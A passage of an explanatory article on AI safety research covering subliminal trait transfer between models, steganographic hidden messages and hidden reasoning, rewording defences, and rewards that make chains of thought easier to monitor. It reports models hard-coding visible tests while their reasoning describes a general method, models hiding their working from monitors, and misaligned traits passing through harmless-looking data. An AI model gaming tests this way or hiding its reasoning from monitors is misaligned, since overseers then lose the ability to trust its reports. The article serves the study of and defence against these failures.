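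In the 2023 study, training seems to have helped people because it favoured details that both they and CLIP could recognise. The adjectives most typical of ClipCap's captions changed from words like "young", "biological" and "trendy" to colours. The caption that had reproduced "digital art selected for the #" became "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The captions stayed fluent, which the researchers attribute to starting from a model that already wrote good English.

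Starting with a fluent model and freezing the reader doesn't guarantee this result. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioning model in a similar way, people scored 75% with its captions, slightly below the 78% they scored with the original ones. The reader's training data may explain part of the difference. CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, while Lazaridou and colleagues' listener had learned only from a collection of 10,000 cartoon scenes, so it may have had more odd responses for a speaker to exploit.

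Training made the captions more useful to people but less like human captions. Their score on CIDEr, a common measure of that similarity, fell from 87.2 to 55.3. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) found that people who could see the French original preferred translations from models trained on a communication task with safeguards against drift. People who saw only the English preferred the model without that training, whose sentences were grammatical but less accurate. How natural a text seems can thus be a poor guide to how much it helps, just as people's ratings of reasoning traces were.

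Harder training tasks may push a writer towards cues that only its reader uses. In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained a COCO version of ClipCap with ten very similar images among the 99 alternatives. CLIP's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.2% on COCO images but fell from 83.6% to 82.0% on the web images. The researchers suspect that the captions had begun to fit CLIP's quirks, though the changes are small.

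Training raised CLIP's accuracy from 26.8% to 36.2% on a collection that includes near-identical video frames. The researchers reported only CLIP's results on these images, so the captions may have gained details that anyone can use, or cues that only CLIP can use. The most informative test would have been to show people the trained captions for the near-identical images and see whether their accuracy also improved or stayed near chance.

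## Training data that passes traits only to related models

Most of the private codes described so far affect models that read them, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal that affects models trained on it. A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too, provided that both had the same base model. Later experiments showed some transfer between unrelated models, though usually much less.

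### Numbers that carry a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute the cause of the effect but use much the same procedure. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher gets a standing instruction (a system prompt), for example to love cats, and then thousands of requests to continue a list of three-digit numbers. The experimenters keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train the student, which starts without the instruction, on those replies and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

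Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the openly available Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared for only four animals. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen students on 25,800 replies from a teacher with a preference for cats. One student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while another that differed only in its training method did so 3% of the time.

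*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect occurs with code and chains of thought as well as numbers. The trait can be misaligned behaviour as well as a preference for certain animals, so reasoning traces that seem harmless to a reader could still pass on a teacher model's misaligned behaviour.

A student model can also gain a skill from text unrelated to that skill. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and removed any text about letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. Training a different set of weights in both the teacher and the student raised the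 student's score to 59.8%.

Two further results from Cloud and colleagues distinguish this channel from an ordinary code. Neither showing the data to models as examples in a prompt nor asking other models to judge it revealed the trait (recounted in Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). The preference also did not transfer when a Qwen model trained on numbers written by GPT-4.1.

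### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learns to read digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora repeated this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had never trained on a digit or a label.

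Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why this can happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the algebra. Suppose that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J record how strongly each weight affects the outputs that the student will copy, and let η be the student's step size. Then:

change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ

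student's first step ≈ η × JᵀJΔ

overlap between that step and Δ ≈ η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher made that change by gradient descent on its own training loss, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its number output is a + b and its liking for owls is a. Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training another copy, the student, to match that output by gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half its liking for owls. In an unrelated model, the number output might also be a + b but the liking for owls might be −a. Training that model to match the same output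 would make it like owls less.

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step and the student one sufficiently small step. The teacher's step must also change the outputs the student copies, or the student's weights stay the same. Real training takes many steps, not one. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the best-known experiment, in which the teacher got its trait from a system prompt and so had the student's starting weights. But Cloud and colleagues did find the effect with teachers that had acquired the trait through training.

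Kitkana and Arora tested whether the argument still holds over many training steps in the digit network. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. The average overlap was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but repeated over many steps it was enough to teach the skill. When they removed that component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

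A student model doesn't always pick up its teacher's trait, even when both start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A small, fully connected network picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion. Two convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none, apparently because learning the confusion hardly changed their teachers' answers about digits.

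### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect in language models comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap training method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

Here α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how varied it can be. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models.

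Nief and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 replies per teacher at many ranks. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64, with weaker effects at higher and lower ranks. When they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning), the effect disappeared. This could explain why Cloud and colleagues found so few animals for which the preference transferred in Qwen. It doesn't show what happened in the OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

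They also found that the effect depends on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

Feng and colleagues replied in November that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when there was enough data. A student trained this way on a million replies from an owl-loving teacher named the owl 86% of the time. Repeating a small set of replies did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

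Transfer therefore does not require LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, likewise found it under full fine-tuning in a small language model, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports the same in a model that handles images and text. But Nief and colleagues were right that LoRA makes a large difference with modest amounts of data. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, which training favours when the weights are less free to change. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened transfer in high-rank students.

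Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which students best predicted unseen replies, the preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. They also tested students under the system prompt used in training, so their results don't address the finding about context.

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the teacher. Blank and colleagues found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to a model's internal activity. When they removed this vector while the teacher generated its numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. The vector shifts both the teacher's numbers and its preferences, so a student that learns to reproduce the shift in numbers also acquires the shift in preferences. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that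 teacher and student shared, and transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If the numbers and the preference were linked by meaning, as nine is linked to cats by the saying that they have nine lives, noise should have weakened the link. The result suggests that accidental connections carry much of the signal, and unrelated models would be unlikely to share those connections.

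### How private the channel is

Feng and colleagues did find a small effect in another model family when they used a million replies from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on these replies named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. Qwen students trained on the same data named it in 57% to 80% of answers.

Tang and colleagues separated the things that related models have in common by using small Pythia models and somewhat larger OLMo models, some of which differed only in their starting weights or only in their original training data. The table gives the share of students that ended with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming it.

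| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain (points) | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different start and data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Different data" means a different order of the same text for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo. In each family, using the same model as teacher and student had the largest effect. A shared initialization helped noticeably in Pythia but not in OLMo, so the theorem's condition is not strictly required in practice. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, though only 14% of students beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

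Part of the signal that passes between models may simply be how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer within a single model remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers among replies, which leaves their overall frequencies unchanged, removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The form of the signal therefore seems to vary between models.

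If a trait passes to another model family through ordinary sentences, the filter may have missed something. In a related method, a teacher with a liking for, say, Catholicism answers everyday instructions, and a filter is meant to remove any answer that hints at it. The liking still passes to students from other families. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1, so part of the signal was in the meaning of the text.

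### What would test a reader reward

None of these experiments rewarded the teacher for its student's results, so they don't show that a reader reward would teach a model to pass on traits this way. Many reader rewards couldn't directly encourage it, because they score a frozen reader on text in its prompt, and the traits pass only through training. This also applies to the reward for teachers trained on a student's success, although related students that later train on those teachers' explanations could still pick up unrelated traits.

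The risk would be greater if the reward came from testing a student after it had trained on the writer's text. Text that moved a related student's weights in a useful direction would then earn reward, even if no reader could learn anything from it. Selection can strengthen such a signal. In a method that Feng and colleagues also studied, researchers choose examples from an existing collection because a hidden instruction, such as one to love owls, makes the preferred answers more likely. Students trained on these examples can acquire the preference described in the instruction. But that method selects examples by measuring the hidden signal directly, while a reader reward would depend only on a noisy test score.

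A direct test would train two copies of one writer, rewarding the first for how well a related student scores after training on its text and the second only for correct answers. Fresh students would then train on each writer's text and solve new problems. The table gives invented figures for how many more points students might gain from the first writer's text than from the second's.

| What the reward selected | Same model as the writer | Same design and data, new starting weights | Another family |
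|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reasoning | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| A familiar style | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| A signal in shared weights | 10 | 2 | 1 |

A student from another model family would separate clear reasoning from a familiar style or a hidden signal, but couldn't tell those two apart. The retrained student could, at least in models like Pythia, where starting weights make a difference. The students would need similar ability, plenty of data and separately tuned learning rates, since Feng and colleagues' results show that a poorly chosen rate can hide the effect. A further check would be to give both writers a harmless preference, such as a favourite animal, and remove every mention of animals from the text the students train on. If related students still picked up the preference more strongly from the first writer than from the second, the reward would have strengthened the hidden channel, whatever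 its effect on the reasoning.

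## How easily models learn a private code

A reader reward can strengthen a private code only if the writer can learn one. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models readily learn to pass on a value they already have inside ordinary-looking text, but mostly fail to learn to work something out inside such text. This is reassuring for monitors, whose usefulness depends on models being unable to reason in secret, but less so for reader rewards, because a writer that already knows the answer only needs to pass it on.

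### Four kinds of text

Discussions of unreadable reasoning often run together four things that differ in how the text looks and what it carries.

| | How the text looks | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Careless illegibility | Odd or garbled | Possibly nothing |
| Encoded reasoning | Odd or garbled | The model's working |
| Hidden message | Ordinary | A value the writer already had |
| Hidden reasoning | Ordinary | Working on something other than the apparent subject |

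Garbled text is easy to notice, but researchers can only tell whether the model is using it by changing or removing it and checking whether the model's answers change. Hidden messages and hidden reasoning are harder to notice because the text reads normally.

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) uses "encoded reasoning" for any reasoning that human readers can't understand, including reasoning inside text that looks ordinary. Schulz and colleagues use the term only for text that isn't disguised as ordinary writing. Readers can therefore easily mistake a result about one of the four for a result about another.

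### Illegible reasoning with no reader in the reward

Reasoning can become hard to read even when nobody rewards the model for its effect on a reader. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, the related R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Legibility fell on harder questions, and it tended to be lower in larger models than in smaller ones trained in the same way. Cutting the reasoning off once it reached a set level of illegibility lowered accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were getting some use out of the illegible text.

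The R1 result has not held up well. R1 is openly available, and various companies host it. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 science questions, changing only the company that hosted the model. GPT-4o graded the reasoning in both runs, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| | Jose's run | Run with another host |
|---|---|---|
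| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The first host had probably set the model up badly. On the questions where its reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the same questions with the second host. Jose accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and added that the grader may have marked down some text that was merely hard to follow. But the comparison between hosts doesn't rule out Jose's other point, that illegible reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning at all, even if clear reasoning would help it more.

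Other evidence from 2025 is mixed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports high legibility and coverage scores for several frontier models, but OpenAI's o3 wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this was an efficient private language, because repeating a word is a poor way to save space. The commenter thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for continuing to write like a person.

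That fits the usual explanation for why chains of thought are readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that models use words in their ordinary senses because they first learned to predict human text. Training on final answers starts with that habit in place, but the training objective has no term that preserves it.

Such training can also leave useless text behind. Reinforcement learning makes a well-rewarded attempt more likely as a whole, including any parts that contributed nothing. Suppose a model solves a problem in three attempts out of eight, and two of the three happen to include the same pointless aside. Training will make the aside more likely along with the steps that mattered. If the reward doesn't depend on length, the aside doesn't lower it and can persist indefinitely.

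An informal experiment found reasoning of this kind in a model trained to approve or reject loan applications according to a rule it had to discover. After training, the model gave mostly the same answers when prevented from writing any reasoning. Its chain of thought looked relevant but was no longer needed. Penalising length might remove such unneeded reasoning, but could also make the remaining text denser. In a one-week project, *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a small model penalised for length began to abbreviate names, though a reader could still tell what the abbreviations meant.

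Useful illegible reasoning seems harder to produce. In another informal test, a researcher rewarded a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for correct maths answers and for reasoning that a second model rated as illegible. After up to 4,000 training steps and about a billion tokens, its illegible reasoning had never performed nearly as well as very short legible reasoning. The model either wrote gibberish that hardly helped or kept doing ordinary maths. It was a weak model, and the researcher did not try many training settings, so a larger model or different settings might have worked. Still, the result makes it less likely that garbled text in a small model is an efficient code.

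A reader reward could reduce careless illegibility, because pointless or garbled text may confuse the reader and lower the writer's score. This is one of the better arguments for such rewards, but it doesn't apply to text that looks garbled to people but still helps the reader.

### Which codes models learned

Schulz and colleagues compared the three kinds of text that carry information. For hidden reasoning, a model had to answer an ordinary request while tracking an unrelated quantity that changed step by step, and record each new value in its answer. For hidden messages, the prompt supplied the values, so the model only had to record them. For encoded reasoning, the model had to track the quantity openly but in an unreadable format, with no ordinary request to answer. The researchers switched off the model's usual chain of thought, so it could write only in its answer.

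They tried three ways of teaching each skill: examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and direct training on finished examples.

| | Encoded reasoning | Hidden messages | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Improved the answers of one model in eight | Worked for several combinations of model and format | Essentially never worked |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned almost at once | Learned in about 100 steps | 69% of values right after 760 steps (guessing gives 50%) |
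| Training on finished examples | Learned within 200 steps | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps | Learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in six cases out of eleven |

In the other five cases, the models had not learned hidden reasoning when the researchers stopped training, usually after about ten times as much training as it took to learn hidden messages. Two of those runs stopped after only twice as much as hidden messages took, so they are weaker evidence of failure.

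The evidence that models learn encoded reasoning easily comes mainly from training. The paper describes all three methods as teaching it readily, but this overstates the result for the first, which puts examples in the prompt. With that method, only GPT-5.5 answered more accurately by using encoded reasoning than by answering immediately. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) also found that prompting couldn't get any of the open models they tested to reason in a simple cipher, even to name the capital of Hawaii.

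When hidden reasoning failed, the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first steps internally and then wrote them down, which amounts to passing a hidden message. To get further, a model would have had to read back its own disguised values and continue from them.

### Why passing a value is easier than computing with one

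Suppose a model has to keep a running total through ten additions. If it already knows all the totals, it can record each one separately, and a slip in the fourth does no harm to the tenth. If it has to compute through the text, every total depends on the one before. With an invented success rate of 95% per step:

chance that the tenth value is right, if already known = 0.95

chance that all ten steps are right, if computed through the text = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

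Accumulating errors explain only part of the difficulty of hidden reasoning, because models quickly learned encoded reasoning, which has the same chain of steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is how much the model must do at once. A language model produces each word or word fragment in a single pass through its network. In hidden reasoning, that pass may have to recover the previous value, update it, disguise the result and continue a sensible sentence about something else. Passing a message doesn't require recovering or updating a value, and encoded reasoning doesn't require writing a sensible sentence about something else. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not design the experiments to test it.

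The exception they found is consistent with this. One of their ordinary tasks called for many arbitrary choices, so a model could use those choices to record values without making its answer worse. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to reason covertly on this task. It got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. Random guessing would score 50%. A much smaller model learned to record the values perfectly after about twenty steps of reinforcement learning on the task.

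In these successful runs, the models seem to have used the hidden text. When the researchers changed one recorded value, most of the trained models that had learned hidden reasoning carried the error forward instead of returning to the correct sequence.

Another run on the easy task rewarded only the final answer, which is closer to how a reader reward works. The smaller model stayed at chance. A model with about eleven times as many parameters reached 100% by step 30 and began using the hidden reasoning method its prompt described. A reward for results alone can teach hidden reasoning when the task allows it and the model is capable enough, at least if the model is given the method.

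The researchers designed these experiments to measure the most that models can learn, and they explicitly instructed or trained the models to hide things. But they used the strongest training methods on small and mid-sized models, and gave frontier models only examples in a prompt. Where models differed under the same method, a more capable model succeeded. There may also be an easy way of hiding things that works in any text and that neither the researchers nor the models found. Hidden reasoning was hard for the models tested in 2026, but it could be easier for stronger ones.

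### What a writer with the answer needs

Many of the models trained with a reader reward already have the answer, so they don't have to work anything out in their text. Cetin and colleagues' teacher has the full solution in its prompt, Kim and Lee's translator receives a finished solution, and the speakers in the picture games know which picture is the target. Any of them could raise the reader's score with a hidden message, and models learned to send hidden messages easily. Models' failures at hidden reasoning don't protect against this, because a model that already has the answer can hide a message without hidden reasoning.

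This is an awkward side effect of separating solving from explaining, which gives the writer the answer before it starts to write.

How much information the writer must pass on depends on the reader's task. A reader choosing among four answers needs two bits, since two yes-or-no signals can distinguish four options. A verifier that accepts or rejects a solution needs only one bit. It can already see the stated answer, so the useful bit is whether to trust that answer. The prompt for Kirchner and colleagues' prover supplies something close to this bit by assigning the prover a helpful or sneaky role. Under one of their rewards, the prover's style revealed which role it had, which is a one-bit signal.

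But a message also needs a reader that understands it. In Schulz and colleagues' tests, the decoder was either a program that knew the code or a fresh copy of the same model with a written description of it. A frozen reader has no such description, so the writer would have to find by chance signals that already work on that reader, as Wang and colleagues' speaker did.

Training also gives the writer little incentive to hide an answer that it can state openly, so a carelessly designed reader reward is more likely to produce open leaks, as with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor, than hidden messages. Hidden messages become a greater concern once developers penalise leaks, but developers could also penalise private codes.

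### Rewording the text before the reader sees it

Rewording can defend against private codes as well as test for them. Roger and Greenblatt tried it against codes they had built themselves. Under the right conditions, none of these codes could carry more than 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 170 English words) of reworded text.

Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options, so even this limit leaves room for a short message. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each takes about 10 bits:

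text needed for one answer = 10 bits / 3 bits per kilobyte ≈ 3.3 kilobytes, or about 570 words

The DeepSeek-R1 traces that Roytburg and colleagues collected averaged 4,767 tokens, or about 19 kilobytes at four characters per token. At the maximum rate, a trace of that length could carry the roughly 10-bit answer more than five times over. Ten intermediate results of the same size would take about 100 bits and would not fit. Rewording therefore protects better against long hidden reasoning than against the short messages that would be enough to earn a reader reward.

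Later experiments tested whether real models depend on the wording of their reasoning. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) describes one at Anthropic. The team took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another Claude model reword them. They trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the reworded traces. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new problems, but the second should have done clearly worse if the original wording had carried essential information. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the reasoning did more than give the model extra time.

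A small gap could still conceal a larger effect if the rewording had broken only part of a code. Assuming that the loss is proportional to the share broken:

most that a code could contribute = gap in accuracy / share of the code that rewording breaks

A participant in the online discussion of the test thought it was safe to assume that rewording broke at least a fifth of any code. Any code would then have contributed at most about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole contributed over 50. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the company's report about that model, accuracy was again nearly identical with original and reworded traces, at about 86.4%.

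Both tests measure whether the wording helps the model that wrote it. They would miss a message hidden for another reader, because losing it would not lower the writer's own accuracy. A test for a reader reward should compare the reader's scores with the original and reworded text.

Codes like the one behind "Mike has a hat" can also survive ordinary rewording. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports that messages carried by the content of the reasoning withstood it in four open models. A rewrite thorough enough to change the content might remove them, but it could remove useful reasoning too.

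Even light rewording can damage a text. In one of Roger's published examples, the model correctly finds that csc 330° is −2. Where it was about to check the calculation, the reworded version reads "This is wrong," which would mislead anyone using the trace to judge the solution. Rewording a model's reasoning while it is still working can also distract the model. In an exploratory test, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

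### Decoding from inside the model

Interpretability researchers may be able to work out what an unreadable text means by studying the model's internal activity. Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a simple cipher and answer in English, then tried to recover the reasoning without the key. Their main tool, the logit lens, converts the model's internal activity partway through the network into a word, as if the network ended there.

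In the middle and later layers, the lens often produced the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. A small model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning. The method recovered much of the reasoning, especially when the researchers kept only the words that the lens rated most likely. The test questions were simple, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

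The cipher was also a favourable case for the lens. The model had learned it from translations of its own earlier English reasoning, and the training adjusted the model only slightly, so it may still have reasoned in English internally and converted each word at the end. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word, and the lens could return meaningless fragments.

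Other tools describe internal activity in whole sentences instead of single words. Anthropic warns in its report on Claude Mythos Preview that its tool may invent details. The company still treats a concept as solidly supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several positions in the text.

Hidden messages are harder to detect than a cipher. If every word is ordinary English, the lens may return only those words, with no sign that the choice of words carries information. A description of the writer's internal activity might mention the answer, but a writer that has the answer in its prompt would probably represent it whether or not it was passing the answer on. And if the message works through a quirk of the reader, as it did in the picture game, part of the code is in the reader. Researchers would then have to examine the reader's internal activity as well,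 which requires access to both models.

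## Rewarding reasoning for what it reveals about the output

A model can learn to fit its reasoning to a particular reader only if that reader has some part in the training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train a model without a separate reader. They reward a chain of thought for how well it predicts the output that follows it, compared with the model's other chains for the same problem. They aim to improve monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is about to do. Several monitors that had no part in the training did much better afterwards, but they report no test with people.

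### How the reward works

For each problem, the writer produces a group of chains, each followed by an output. The training program then calculates how probable each output would have been after every chain in the group:

reward = [log P(output | its own chain) − log (average of P(output | chain) over the group)] / length of the output

The average of this value over many chains estimates the mutual information between chain and output, which is how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the problem. The calculation doesn't require correct answers, examples of misbehaviour or a monitor's verdict.

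Suppose the task is to write a program that converts degrees to radians, and the writer can see two of the tests, for 90 and 60 degrees. After chain 1, it hard-codes the answers to those two tests, so its program fails on every other angle. After chain 2, it uses the general formula. The table gives invented figures for three pairs of chains. For simplicity, it treats these two programs as the only possible ones and leaves out the division by length.

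| What the two chains say | Chance of hard-coding after chain 1 | After chain 2 | Reward for each chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 announces the hard-coding, chain 2 rules it out | 90% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Both give only the formula | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both give only the formula, but the writer hard-codes after the opening "To solve this" and not after "To find this" | 90% | 10% | 0.59 |

In the first row, the reward for chain 1 is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.59. The private code in the third row gets the same reward, because the model that calculates the probabilities also wrote the code and can decode it.

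Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) introduced the mutual information reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* and found signs of this problem. They trained a small Qwen model to solve simple equations while making a monitor expect a wrong answer, which gave the model a reason to hide its working. In one of five runs with the reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor, and in three it hid its reasoning only partly. In the fifth, the reasoning became unreadable to the monitor and had by far the highest estimated mutual information, though the model then failed at the equations.

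### A penalty on changing what a chain leads to

To make new codes costly, Anwar and colleagues later added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain. It compares the writer's probabilities with those of the same model before this training:

change = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

This is the chi-squared divergence. Training sets a budget for it and increases the weight of the penalty whenever the writer exceeds the budget.

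Suppose the original model in the example hard-coded 90% of the time after announcing it, 10% after ruling it out and 50% after giving only the formula. The open statements in the first row then count as no change, because they lead to the same outputs as before. With the code in the third row, the chance of hard-coding rises from 50% to 90% after one opening and falls to 10% after the other. Each of these changes comes to 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64, which is over the budget of 0.4 in the team's main coding experiment.

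The penalty works similarly to freezing the reader in other methods, because it makes the writer rely on what its text already led to. The writer can still choose different chains, so its behaviour can change. The penalty also can't remove a code the model already had before this training, and two of the team's experiments started from models that had learned to conceal what they were doing. The team says the penalty doesn't guarantee against hidden reasoning. The later experiments don't include the equations task, so nobody knows whether the penalty would have prevented the code that appeared there.

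Another change focuses training on the worst chains. The most informative quarter of chains in each group receive the same capped reward, so the writer gains little from making its clearest chains even clearer.

### Recovering what training for brevity removed

Training a model to reason briefly saves computation but can remove steps that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for brevity on the GPQA science questions and then applied their reward. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, and the team took the geometric mean of the two scores.

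| Model | Median length in tokens | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.794 |
| After training for brevity | 261 | 3.480 |
| After the mutual information reward | 384 | 3.657 |

The reward recovered 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on material outside the training data, with 42.4% on the specialist questions in MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME maths.

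The recovery on GPQA is 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Scores from two other judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each rose by 0.19. The scores are meant to reflect whether an unaided person could follow the text, but only models gave them. The absolute scores also seem to depend on the set-up, because a separate comparison in the same paper lists a model recovered under the same settings at 3.465, below the main result for the model trained for brevity.

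Longer text may explain much of this improvement. As a control, the team trained a model with the ordinary reward for correct answers plus a reward for every token of reasoning. That model scored 3.702, slightly higher than the model trained with the mutual information reward, but its chains averaged 754 tokens, compared with 515 for the other model. Among chains of similar length, the model trained with the mutual information reward scored 0.10 points higher than the model trained for brevity.

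### Models that concealed what they did

The evidence is stronger for a Qwen2.5-7B model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to pass visible programming tests without looking suspicious to a monitor. It had learned to hard-code answers while its reasoning described a general method. Hidden tests showed which programs passed only the visible tests, so labelling them didn't depend on a judge's opinion. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model read only the reasoning and flagged suspected cheating.

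| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating flagged (recall) | False alarms | Mean tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Reward without penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Reward for length alone | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

The length control produced almost as much text as the full method, yet the monitor caught hardly any of the cheating, so more text explains little of the gain here. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more cheating but raised five times as many false alarms, and the writer produced fewer than half as many correct programs. Even with the full method, the monitor missed well over half of the cheating, and recall varied considerably between the five training runs (standard error 7.2 points).

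In the team's degrees-to-radians example, the starting model's reasoning gives the formula, but its code handles only 90 and 60 degrees. After training, the reasoning describes code that will return fixed values for those two angles and nothing for any other.

The writer also cheated much less, although the reward ignores correctness. To find out why, the team had the starting model write code from the trained writer's chains. The starting model produced correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own chains. The trained writer did about as well from the same chains, at 48.2%. Training had therefore mostly taught the writer to produce chains that led to honest code. This is also evidence against a new private language, since the starting model would not have known it, though the comparison measures only whether the programs were correct.

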